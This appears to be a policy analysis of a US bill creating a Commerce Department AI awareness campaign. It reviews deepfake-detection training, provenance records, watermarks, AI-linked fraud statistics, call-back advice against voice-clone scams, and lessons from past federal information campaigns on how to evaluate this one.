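The general lesson made some people doubt genuine photographs. Accuracy on real images fell in three of the five groups after that lesson, while the matching lesson caused no clear drop. Hashmi and colleagues didn't see this problem in their video experiment, where people wrongly rejected real clips about as often after feedback as before.

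Doubting real media is a serious problem because most media are real. Suppose someone judges 80 percent of both real and fake images correctly, and sees 1,000 images in a week, of which 50 are fake. They will catch 40 fakes but also reject 190 real images, so more than four in five of the images they call fake will be real. A course that made them more suspicious of all media could easily leave them worse informed.

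The effect of training can last. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants five months later and found no significant decline in any group. The main retest reused the earlier pictures, but accuracy on new ones was similar. People who dropped out may have remembered less. A bigger concern is that the training will become outdated before people forget it.

Feedback alone helps less. Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after every clip and then showed them the same clips again. Accuracy rose to 68 percent on both collections, so people still got about a third of the videos wrong after being told the answers. Some changed answers that had been right the first time.

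The age results are mildly encouraging for a campaign aimed partly at older people. In the face experiment, participants aged 18 to 24 started out better than older groups, but age made no consistent difference to how much people learned. However, all the participants had signed up for paid online studies, so they were probably comfortable with computers.

### Signed records

The bill asks for good ways to detect "provenance information", which is a different task from staring at a picture. The main system is Content Credentials, built on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It works like this:

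1. A camera or program writes a record of how it made the file, including whether it used AI.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the file, and adds this to the record. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate connects the key to a company, such as the camera's maker.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
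5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate. If anyone has altered the picture or the record without signing the change, the check fails.

The main weakness is that the record can be separated from the picture. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and many websites delete the record when people upload an image. Guo and colleagues write that the warning labels platforms add also disappear when people crop or repost an image.

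A valid signature also doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. It shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the photographer could have staged the scene or photographed a fake on a screen. The signing process can also fail. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make one Nikon model sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

By late 2025 OpenAI and Adobe were attaching these records to AI images, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was attaching them to ordinary photographs, but few people saw them. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms that October, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and only in the video's description. A law California passed that year would require large platforms to show such data from 2027, which might help more than teaching people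 to look for it.

For now, a missing record of origin is very weak evidence that an image is fake. Suppose 1,000 images reach someone's phone, 10 of them fake, and only 5 percent of the genuine ones still carry a record. About 950 images will have no record, including all 10 fakes. An image without a record then has a 1.05 percent chance of being fake, against 1 percent for any image. Old family photographs, pictures from most phones and almost everything people forward in a chat would lack a record. Commerce should tell people that an intact record is useful evidence of a file's origin, but that a missing one is almost no evidence that the file is fake.

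### Watermarks and detection software

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. For images, the generator makes tiny pixel changes that people can't see but matching software can detect.

For text, one method uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step and nudges the chatbot towards one half. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will pick from the favored half about 50 percent of the time, which is about 100 words in a 200-word passage, give or take 7. A count of 140 would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance. The method needs a fairly long passage and some freedom in the choice of words, and rewriting the text weakens the pattern.

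Google says it had put its SynthID watermark on more than 20 billion items by November 2025. But a detector for one company's watermark can't recognize another's, and a person who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off. The people most likely to deceive are also the most likely to avoid watermarks and records, so the absence of either is weak evidence that an item wasn't made with AI.

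Detection software doesn't need cooperation from the generator's maker. Developers train a model on thousands of real and fake examples until it learns statistical differences between them. The model then scores each new item, and the developer chooses how high a score counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but mislabels more real media as fake.

How well detection software works depends heavily on the test. Hashmi and colleagues cite detectors that were 87.5 to 97.5 percent accurate on the same videos where people were 63 percent accurate. But in *Is this real?*, a 2026 comparison, people did better than software on video, though they struggled with still images. Detectors do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on but often fail on compressed files or fakes from new generators.

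Schools often use text detectors, and platforms and banks run other kinds out of public view. Consumers who buy a detector have reason to be careful. The FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when testing found it was 53 percent accurate on general writing. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a wrong result can also do more harm than no result, because it can push people into mistakes they would not have made on their own.

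These tools are not much use during a phone call, because a caller's voice comes with no signed record and few people have a detector that runs while they talk.

### How much fraud involves AI

Older Americans report losing far more money to internet crime than any other age group. The table uses complaints from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers all internet crime, though fraud accounts for almost 85 percent of the losses. Each average is total losses divided by the number of complaints, including those with no loss.

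| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,300 |

People of all ages told the FTC they had lost $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, including $3.5 billion to impostors, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). People aged 60 and over reported more than $3 billion of the total, up from about $600 million in 2020. The $3 billion figure is probably a considerable undercount, because only 46 percent of fraud reports gave an age, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The FTC's database also includes reports from the FBI,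 so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

Most victims never report anything, so the true cost is very uncertain. The FTC estimates that older adults lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. Losses above $100,000 made up 6 percent of older people's loss reports but 70 percent of the money they reported losing, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*.

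AI's share is even less certain. In 2025, the FBI began counting complaints that mentioned AI. It found 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. The FTC's report on older adults has no figures on AI.

The FBI has said its figures for AI-assisted fraud may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That seems right, since victims who don't realize a voice or photograph was synthetic won't report that AI was used. Some errors inflate the figures instead, because a person who fell for a good human impersonator may blame AI.

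The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the real cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, far more than the $893 million reported to the FBI. The group's estimate for all online crime is about seven times the reported losses, and multiplying $893 million by the same number gives $6.3 billion. The group therefore seems to have assumed that victims of AI fraud report it as rarely as victims of online crime in general, which may not be true.

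Investment scams accounted for about $632 million of the AI-linked losses. All other scams, including those that use AI to impersonate a relative, accounted for around $261 million. Fake-grandchild scams are the most vivid example of AI fraud, but they probably don't account for most of the losses.

### What inoculation can do

The bill's word "inoculate" has a technical meaning in psychology. In the 1960s William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a virus after a vaccine. People first get a warning that someone will try to manipulate them. Then they see a weakened example of the trick, with an explanation of how it works, so that they recognize it later.

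The largest field trial concerned misinformation. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran 90-second YouTube ads about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers, and a similar group who had not seen the ads, to identify the technique in a headline. Among the 22,632 people who answered, those who had seen the ads did about 5 percent better on average. The gain is small, though a cheap ad could reach millions of people. The quiz also tested whether people could recognize a trick, which is easier than resisting one.

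A 2014 experiment by Scheibe and colleagues was much closer to the bill's purpose. They telephoned past fraud victims, many of them older, and warned them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher who had worked as a telemarketer called with a mock scam. Some people had been warned about the same scam and others about a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but its effect weakened between two weeks and four, while the effect of the other warning did not.

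The result suggests that a campaign can help without describing every new scam. The experiment is also one of the few that measured what people did when a stranger asked them for something. But refusing a request in a mock call is only a proxy for avoiding a financial loss, and no participant heard a loved one's voice.

Reminders seem necessary. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens and colleagues found in 2025 that inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, that the benefit shrank as people forgot the lesson, and that a booster helped restore it. Burke and colleagues found in 2022 that short online lessons reduced people's interest in fraudulent investment offers, and that a later reminder helped preserve the effect. A Commerce campaign that ran its scam warnings for one month a year would lose much of their value before the next round.

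### A call from a grandchild

A scammer copies Daniel's voice from a video Daniel posted online, then calls his 78-year-old grandmother, Ruth. Sounding exactly like her grandson, the caller tells her through tears that he has hit someone with his car and needs $9,000 for bail within the hour. He begs her not to tell his parents.

Suppose Commerce has taught Ruth to listen for flaws, such as flat emotion, odd pauses or missing breaths. She first has to suspect the call, which is hard when the voice sounds like Daniel's. Then she has to judge the voice while it is crying, over a phone line that removes much of the detail. If she did as well as the listeners in the 2025 voice experiment, she would still miss about four clones in ten, and she would probably do worse, because they were sitting calmly with headphones. The advice can also lead her to hang up on Daniel and do nothing when he really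 has crashed and is calling on a bad line.

Now suppose Ruth has learned to hang up and call back. She ends the call and rings Daniel on the number already saved in her phone, not one the caller gave her. He answers from work, and the scam fails without Ruth having to judge the voice. If he really had been in trouble, she would have lost a couple of minutes.

To get around this advice, the scammer would have to take over Daniel's phone number as well as imitate his voice. Criminals can sometimes persuade a phone company to move a number to their own device, which is called a SIM swap. But the FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with more than 32,000 about people impersonating the government.

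Daniel may not pick up, a problem several participants raised in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), which is based on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Ruth should then call his parents, whatever the caller said about secrecy. If nobody answers, she should still wait, because a real court will take the bail money an hour later.

Many people in the focus groups already called relatives to check suspicious messages, and many had agreed on a family code word. One blind or low-vision participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) described her family doing the same after fake emergency calls reached older people she knew. Code words are especially useful for people who can't check a face on a screen, though they have to remember the word and ask for it. A personal question, such as the name of a relative's first dog, is weaker because the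 answer may be on social media or in stolen data.

Like listening for mistakes, the code word and the call back work only if Ruth thinks to use them, and a perfect voice clone gives her no reason to. Commerce could fix this by advising people to hang up and call back whenever anyone urgently asks for money, even if they are certain who is calling. Families would need to agree on this in advance, so that Daniel isn't hurt when Ruth hangs up on him.

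### Which advice will last

Advice to look for flaws in AI-made media becomes less useful as AI improves. Developers can remove any flaw that people learn to notice, such as a strange earring or a flat voice, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Advice to ask for a video call has the same problem. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video meeting in which the colleagues on screen were deepfakes.

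Calling back should remain useful much longer because it doesn't depend on the quality of the fake. It also works against a human impostor, so Ruth doesn't need to know whether AI was involved. Better AI could still make calling back harder, for instance by flooding Daniel's phone with calls while another system talks to his grandmother. She would then need to wait and keep trying to reach him, but she still wouldn't need to recognize a fake voice.

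For photographs and videos, the equivalent is to check where they came from. A person who sees a shocking clip of a senator can look for the same event in several news outlets, which doesn't require judging the image itself. Signed records of a file's origin may eventually make this easier if platforms keep and display them. Commerce could still show people a few current fakes, as long as it presented them as evidence of how convincing fakes are and not as a guide to spotting future ones.

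Investment scams need different advice, because calling back often doesn't help. The victim may have spent weeks talking to a friendly stranger, and the number they have saved is the scammer's. According to the FBI, these schemes show victims invented profits, then demand taxes and fees when they try to withdraw. A durable rule would be never to invest through a person or group met online without first asking someone outside the conversation, such as a relative or a bank, and looking up the firm with a regulator. This is harder to teach than calling a grandson, since the victim has to doubt a relationship as well as a voice, but investment scams account for most of the known AI-linked losses.

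## Would the bill's measures show whether the campaign worked?

The measures probably wouldn't show whether the campaign worked unless Commerce did more than the bill requires. It would have to count how many people saw its advice on scam calls, but it wouldn't have to test whether they had learned anything or compare them with people who hadn't seen it. This matters because two earlier federal campaigns were both heavily advertised and remembered, but only one clearly changed what people did.

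### The four indicators

The text of the Senate companion bill names four indicators: audience reach, engagement, adoption of best practices, and satisfaction with the materials. Suppose Commerce releases a video advising people to hang up and call back when a relative calls asking for money. Someone who watched, shared and praised the video would raise the figures for reach, engagement and satisfaction, even if they later sent money to a stranger posing as a relative.

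Adoption is the only one of the bill's measures that concerns behavior, and it is hard to measure well. The cheapest method is to ask people what they do, but anyone who has seen the video knows the right answer and may give it even if they don't follow the advice. Much of the campaign, such as the material on how banks use AI to detect fraud, also doesn't give people a practice to adopt.

None of the four listed indicators directly tests understanding, although improving AI consumer literacy is one of the campaign's two stated aims. The bill arguably requires such a test anyway. Commerce must choose the indicators "necessary to evaluate the effectiveness" of the campaign, and it could hardly evaluate a literacy campaign without measuring literacy. But the department could reply that Congress listed the indicators it wanted and left the choice of any others to the Secretary.

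The bill also requires less baseline data than it appears to. Commerce must collect "any baseline data necessary" for a comparison, but people can't see or like the campaign's materials before they exist, so adoption is the only one of the four indicators that needs to be measured before the campaign. Commerce might be able to comply with one survey of people's habits.

Commerce could revise the indicators every year, so it could add a knowledge test, report a poor result once, and then replace the test with an easier measure. Keeping a few questions the same throughout the campaign would make such a change easier to notice.

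### Anti-smoking advertisements that worked

In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched Tips From Former Smokers. The campaign's advertisements showed people badly injured by smoking, such as a man with a hole in his throat where his voice box had been. Many of the advertisements gave a phone number for help with quitting.

*Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 35,275 survey responses from 9,653 smokers between 2012 and 2018. The campaign ran more heavily in some television markets and months than in others, so the researchers could check whether smokers tried to quit more often where and when more ads ran.

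The researchers measured exposure in gross rating points, which are the percentage of an audience that sees an advertisement multiplied by the number of times they see it. The campaign averaged 1,200 points a quarter, equivalent to reaching 60 percent of smokers 20 times each. They estimated that without advertising, 32.5 percent of smokers would have tried to quit in the past three months, and that the average exposure raised that by 3.9 percentage points.

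Over seven years this came to about 16.4 million extra attempts to quit. About 7 percent lasted six months, and after allowing for later relapses, the researchers estimated that roughly a million people had quit for at least a year.

Most of these researchers worked for the CDC, so the agency was in effect evaluating its own campaign. Places with more advertising may also have differed in other ways, but the CDC ran an experiment that largely avoids this second problem. *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?* (Davis, Shafer and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. In 2013 the CDC grouped 190 television markets by characteristics linked to smoking, such as income and education, and randomly chose 67 to get about three times as much television advertising as the rest. Afterwards, 38.8 percent of smokers in those 67 markets had tried to quit,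 compared with 34.9 percent in the others.

Other data fit this result. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) found the same link in a separate federal health survey. *The Dose–Response Relationship Between Tobacco Education Advertising and Calls to Quitlines* (Davis, Alexander and colleagues, 2015) counted calls, which don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. When the advertisements gave the quitline number, an extra 100 rating points a week was associated with 89 more calls a week in a typical area code.

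The campaign went off the air around September 2025. In the first half of 2026, calls to an organization that runs quitlines in 19 states were 25 percent lower than a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026). The government had also cut funding for state anti-smoking programmes, so the end of the advertisements probably explains only part of the fall.

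The adult smoking rate reached a record low of 9 percent in 2025, according to ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). The rate has been falling for decades, partly because of taxes and smoking bans, so the national trend can't show how much the advertisements contributed.

### Anti-drug advertisements that didn't

Congress gave the White House drug policy office more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004 for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which aimed mainly to keep young people from starting to use marijuana and inhalants. The research company Westat evaluated the campaign under contracts worth $42.7 million, according to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). Interviewers visited young people and their parents up to four times between 1999 and 2004, so Westat could check whether young people who had seen more of the advertisements were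 less likely to have started using marijuana by the next visit.

The campaign did well on reach and satisfaction. It bought enough airtime for young people to see an average of 2.5 of its advertisements a week. Interviewers played people advertisements that had aired, mixed with some that never had. About 45 percent said they had seen the aired ones and 11 percent said they had seen the unaired ones, so most of the memories were probably genuine. Recall rose over the years, and young people's opinions of the advertisements improved.

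But the campaign doesn't seem to have reduced drug use. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reported the main results from a sample of 8,117 young people in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. Most analyses found no effect, and a few suggested the opposite of the intended one. Young people who had seen more advertisements by the third round were slightly more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth, though this result was only borderline statistically significant.

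Young people who saw more of the advertisements were also more likely to think that their peers used marijuana regularly. Perhaps constant warnings made drug use look normal. Commerce's campaign would carry a similar risk, because one of its two aims is to tell people how common AI is. Hearing that many people ask chatbots about their health could encourage someone to start before they know what can go wrong.

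The evaluation had weaknesses. Westat had no baseline because the campaign's main phase began before the first interviews, and no randomly chosen group without advertisements because the campaign ran nationwide. Westat instead compared young people with similar backgrounds who had seen different amounts of advertising. GAO judged the findings credible, but the drug policy office objected that it had since changed the campaign considerably. GAO accepted that nobody had data on the new version but noted that earlier overhauls had not produced good results either.

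Two local studies did find benefits. One, of students in 45 South Dakota high schools, found that the advertisements seemed to work better alongside drug education lessons. The other, in two cities, found less drug use among teenagers drawn to risk and excitement. The national campaign's disappointing result in those years therefore doesn't prove that anti-drug advertising never works.

National surveys showed marijuana use falling after 2002. A GAO official told Youth Today that the drug policy office began presenting this decline to Congress as evidence of success as it became clearer that the evaluation would not show that the advertisements had worked. But in one of the surveys, the decline had begun before the campaign's main phase. The bill would let Commerce evaluate its own work without a comparison group, so Commerce could similarly cite a drop in AI scams or a rise in AI literacy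 as evidence that its campaign worked.

A campaign can also teach people something false. *Just say know*, a history of British drug education, reports that researchers surveyed 700 people aged 13 to 20 before and after a government campaign against heroin in the 1980s. Afterwards, 95 percent had heard of the campaign, and young people knew more about the health risks. But more of them also wrongly believed that heroin inevitably kills its users. A campaign about deepfakes could leave people believing that any odd-looking photograph is fake. None of the bill's four indicators would detect that, but a good knowledge test would.

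### The switch to digital television

Commerce has helped run a large public information campaign before. In 2009, full-power television stations had to stop sending analog signals. Households that used an antenna with an analog television needed a converter box, a digital television or a subscription to a service such as cable. NTIA, a Commerce agency, offered each household up to two $40 coupons for converter boxes, and the government and broadcasters spent many months telling people about the change.

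*Digital Television Transition* (Goldstein 2008) reported to Congress on a survey of 1,010 adults taken almost a year before the planned switch to digital television. About 84 percent had heard of the switch. But of the households at risk of losing their television service, 45 percent planned to do nothing or something that would not work, while 30 percent of unaffected households planned to prepare unnecessarily. Measuring awareness alone would have given a misleading picture of whether people knew what to do.

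A better measure was whether a household's televisions would still work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* reports that the share of completely unready households fell from 9.6 percent in June 2008 to 5.1 percent at the start of February 2009. By then the coupon programme had reached its funding limit and had a waiting list. Congress postponed the deadline from February to June and provided more money, including $90 million for education and outreach to vulnerable groups. Just before the June switch, 2.5 percent of households, or about 2.8 million, were still unready.

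That average concealed large gaps. About 5.1 percent of African-American households were unready, compared with 1.9 percent of white ones. The AI bill requires Commerce to report its results but not to break them down by group, so the overall figure could look good even if the campaign failed older people, whom the scam outreach is supposed to help.

It is hard to know how much the publicity contributed, because every household faced much the same deadline, coupons and advertisements, and the threat of a blank screen would have persuaded many people to act anyway. But staggering the change did give officials four months' warning of what callers in the rest of the country might ask. Hundreds of stations switched early, in February, and almost a third of the calls to the government's help line the next day were about reception or technical problems.

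### What made the difference

The anti-drug campaign had heavy exposure, so exposure alone was not enough to make a campaign work. The campaigns differed most clearly in what they asked people to do. The anti-smoking campaign asked smokers to try to quit and gave them a number to call for help. The television campaign asked affected households to make a purchase and helped pay for it. The anti-drug campaign asked most young people to continue not using drugs. It changed its main age group twice, and its messages ranged from how to refuse drugs to what "cool people" do.

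Much of the AI Campaign would look more like the anti-drug effort, because it would have to cover topics as varied as financial trading, legal rights and careers, mostly without asking people to do anything specific. The scam advice does ask for a specific action, and "hang up and call back" is as simple as calling a quitline. That advice probably has the best chance of producing a measurable change, so Commerce should evaluate it separately.

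The campaign's advice would still be harder to evaluate than anti-smoking advice. A smoker can try to quit the same evening, but someone who learns to check a suspicious call by calling back may not get a scam call for years. The Commerce Department could not measure the campaign's effect simply by counting calls to a help line.

Exposure is also expensive. Davis and colleagues calculated that, in the 2013 experiment, raising the share of smokers who had seen an advertisement by one percentage point cost about $440,000 through online video and $1 million through television. Those prices are old, and the first few points of awareness are usually cheaper than later ones. Even so, a campaign with a total budget of $2 million a year could not come close to the exposure that the anti-smoking advertisements had.

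### A better test, with made-up numbers

Commerce could copy the idea behind the 2013 experiment by starting its advertisements in some places before others. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose Commerce sorts 40 medium-sized television markets into 20 pairs with similar populations. It draws lots to decide which market in each pair gets the advertisements now and which gets them six months later. The early and late groups each have 10 million adults in total.

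A polling company interviews 2,000 adults in each group before the advertisements start, and another 2,000 in each group six months later, just before the advertisements start in the late markets. The interviews include a short knowledge test. Researchers also make mock scam calls, at unannounced times, to people who have agreed to take part in such a study. Nobody loses any money, and the researchers explain afterwards that the calls were fake.

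In those six months the advertisements get 100 million views in the early markets, or ten for every adult.

| Illustrative result | Early markets, before and after | Late markets, before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the advertisements | 5%, 70% | 5%, 8% | +62 points |
| Know that chatbots can invent facts | 50%, 57% | 50%, 57% | 0 |
| Say they would call back | 60%, 72% | 60%, 65% | +7 points |
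| Fall for the mock scam | 20%, 18% | 20%, 18% | 0 |

This campaign looks like a success on the bill's indicators. It has 100 million views, and the share of people who say they follow its main advice has risen by 12 points. If viewers also liked the advertisements, Commerce could send Congress a very favorable report.

The campaign has had no measurable effect on what people know about chatbots. Knowledge rose by seven points in the early markets, but it rose just as much where the advertisements had not aired on television, perhaps because people had read the news or caught a chatbot making a mistake. Anyone who surveyed only the early markets would have attributed the whole increase to the campaign. The advertisements changed what people said they would do about a suspicious call, but not how often they fell for one.

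The advertisements could have a small effect even if the table shows a zero. With 2,000 people in each survey, chance alone could shift the knowledge comparison by four or five points. This is also a reason to concentrate the advertisements in a few markets. If Commerce spread 100 million views across the whole country, there would be fewer than four for every ten adults, so even a good advertisement would barely change the average.

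Suppose instead that the share of people falling for the mock scam had dropped from 20 to 12 percent in the early markets and from 20 to 18 percent in the late markets. The advertisements would then have protected about six people in every hundred, and Commerce would have a strong reason to run them everywhere.

The test would have some flaws. People in the late markets could find the materials online or get them from relatives, which would make the campaign look less effective than it was. People who volunteer for mock calls may be warier than average. Commerce would also need to hold a few markets back for longer to learn whether the benefits last, because the late markets could no longer serve as a comparison once they had seen the advertisements.

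### Cost and timing

At an assumed $50 each, the 8,000 interviews would cost $400,000. Mock calls, ethical review and analysis might bring the total to about $1 million. The evaluation of the anti-drug campaign cost about 3.5 percent of what Congress gave the campaign through 2004. CBO's average for a similar cybersecurity campaign was $26 million a year, and 3.5 percent of that is about $900,000.

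A campaign with only $2 million a year could not afford this, but it could test its materials before paying to distribute them. Commerce could show a video to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 people online and quiz everyone two weeks later, probably for tens of thousands of dollars. The test would identify videos that teach nothing even when people watch them, though it would not show whether people notice the videos in ordinary life.

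The bill permits all of this. It does not require the advertisements to start everywhere at once, and the website could open to everyone on the first day. Commerce could also hire an outside evaluator, which would make good results more believable. Congress could pass a short amendment adding a knowledge test and a comparison group to the required measures.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than law. Federal agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more people, and the usual process includes public comment periods of 60 and 30 days. Those periods alone would use up half of the 180 days Commerce has to launch the campaign. If Commerce missed its baseline survey, it could still learn a good deal by drawing lots to choose two groups and comparing them after the campaign, because groups chosen by chance should be similar from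 the start.

The drug policy office expected people to remember its advertisements within months, change their attitudes within one to two years and change their behavior within two to three. If the AI Campaign followed a similar timetable, its first yearly report could show whether people had noticed it, but probably not whether it had changed what they did.

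## What would the bill add to existing federal efforts?

The bill would mainly add outreach to adults as consumers and a requirement to report results. The federal government already teaches the basics of AI, most directly through a free Labor Department course that anyone can take by text message. But most federal AI education is for students and workers, and agencies have published very little about what they learned.

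| Audience | Main agency | Legal basis | Known spending | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School pupils | White House task force, Education Department | 2025 executive order, existing grant laws | Existing grants, plus about $1 million for a competition | More than 20,000 students took part |
| Workers | Labor Department | Existing workforce laws | No published cost for the text course | No published enrolment |
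| Small businesses | Small Business Administration | Small Business Act | Roughly $140 million a year for advice centers, on all subjects | None published for AI |
| Consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act | Part of a $384 million agency budget | None published for AI |
| Colleges, researchers and teachers | National Science Foundation (NSF), Education Department | General research and education laws | $50 million set aside for AI in one college competition | Grants awarded, no outcomes yet |

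### Schools and colleges

President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 set up a White House task force to coordinate federal work on AI education. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025) names the secretaries of Agriculture, Labor, Energy and Education and the director of the NSF as members. It does not name the Secretary of Commerce, though the chair can invite other agencies. The order provides no new money and directs agencies to look for existing grants they can use.

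Its most visible product is the Presidential AI Challenge, in which students propose or build AI tools for problems in their communities. More than 20,000 students took part in the first challenge, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America’s Next Generation of Top AI Talent* (2026). That is about one student in 2,500. The NSF provided close to $1 million so that researchers it already funded could mentor teams and promote the contest.

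Students can take part in the contest without learning how AI works. *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) quotes two education executives who liked the hands-on approach but doubted that it had taught the foundations. One of them, Lisa O'Masta of Learning.com, pointed out that many entries dealt with sensitive subjects and questioned whether students had fully examined the risks. The contest guidebook did ask students to consider whether they were using AI responsibly.

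The Education Department has concentrated on steering money it already gives out. Its *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) has allowed it to favor AI projects in any of its competitive grant programmes since 13 May 2026. Bailey (2026) stresses in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority* that the priority is neither a mandate nor a new programme. Some of the more than 300 parties who commented on the draft wanted national standards for teaching AI literacy. The department declined to set them because it thinks families and the people closest to students should decide what suits each age.

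What children learn about AI therefore depends on where they live. In a national survey of 499 educators that Langreo and Prothero cite, nearly 80 percent said high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. The survey did not measure whether the lessons work. Two senators have asked GAO to study AI in schools, including its effect on achievement. One is Lisa Blunt Rochester, whose 2024 consumer literacy bill supplied much of the awareness bill's text.

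Around the start of 2026, the Department of Education awarded $169 million in college grants for AI and three unrelated priorities. It had set aside $50 million of the competition's funding for AI, according to Carahsoft's *FIPSE Special Projects Program*, a guide for companies that sell technology to colleges.

### The Labor Department's text-message course

On 24 March 2026 the Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", which it developed with the education company Arist. People start it by texting "READY" to 20202, and it takes about ten minutes a day for a week.

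The Department of Labor's AI literacy course is the existing federal effort closest to the bill's awareness campaign. On a page about its AI work, the department describes the course as "for every American", and Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026) reported that it was for people skeptical of the technology. The first lesson shows how common AI is by using route planning and predictive text as examples, both of which are on the bill's list of topics. It also corrects the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers.

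In *Make America AI Ready*, a review on a Princeton University blog, Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) called the course accessible and honest about AI's limitations but found that it contradicts itself. On the last day, it tells people never to give a chatbot medical records or income data, though it had earlier suggested that they enter their medical symptoms and share their monthly expenses.

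The reviewers were surprised that a Labor Department course covered so little about work, largely omitting the use of AI in hiring, employee monitoring and layoffs. They also objected that the final lesson sends people to an AI summit sponsored by Arist, the department's partner. Commerce could face the same criticism if it partnered with AI companies.

GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout* quotes a Labor official who, a week after the launch, described "tremendous positive feedback", but it gives no figures for how many people had enrolled or finished. The department could easily count both, since the course runs by text message. The course also includes quiz questions, so the department may already have better data on what people learned than the awareness bill would require Commerce to collect.

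The Department of Labor has also published a voluntary guide to what AI literacy courses should teach, and has encouraged states to spend existing federal training money on AI skills. Training people through their employers costs far more than sending them texts. In October 2026, Wisconsin announced $6.6 million in federally supported grants for 82 employers to train 3,823 workers in manufacturing and AI (Office of Governor Tony Evers, *Gov. Evers, DWD Announce $6.6 Million in New Grants*, 2026). That is about $1,700 per worker, so an awareness campaign that costs a few cents per adult is unlikely to teach as much.

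### Consumers and small firms

The FTC is the main federal source of advice on scams and deceptive AI products. In the FTC alert *Operation AI Comply*, Puig (2025) warned people about chatbots that supposedly give legal advice and AI business schemes that promise huge earnings. The FTC (2026) told senators that it planned to teach people their rights under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it has since published guides for victims. Many warnings in the FTC's *Consumer Alerts* concern older tricks that scammers can use with or without AI, such as letters about unclaimed life insurance.

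This material is good, but an alert reaches mainly people who subscribe, search for it or read a newspaper that reprints it. The FTC has $383.7 million for fiscal year 2026, according to MLex (2026), and that has to cover antitrust cases and lawsuits as well as public education.

Small firms can already ask a small business development center for advice on technology, and the awareness bill would use the same centers to distribute its materials. The AI for Main Street Act would go further by requiring the centers to help firms evaluate AI.

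### Three narrower bills

| Bill | Audience | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Main Street Act | Small businesses | Make development centers advise on AI | Passed the House on 20 January 2026, went to a Senate committee on 26 January |
| LIFT AI Act | Pupils and teachers, from kindergarten to high school | Let the NSF fund AI lessons and teacher training | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
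| Expanding AI Voices Act | Colleges with less research money, and their students | Write an NSF programme into law | In a House committee since January 2026, Senate version introduced in July |

The House passed the AI for Main Street Act by 395 votes to 14, and the bill then went to the Senate's small business committee. In June, CongressDocket's *AI for Main Street Act* still listed that referral as the last action.

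Congress has acted more recently on the LIFT AI Act. The House Science Committee approved it 34–1, and the committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters. Senators Adam Schiff and Mike Rounds introduced a Senate version in April, according to Congress' *LIFT AI Act* (2026). Rounds also co-sponsors the Senate companion to the awareness bill, so he presumably doesn't think either bill makes the other unnecessary.

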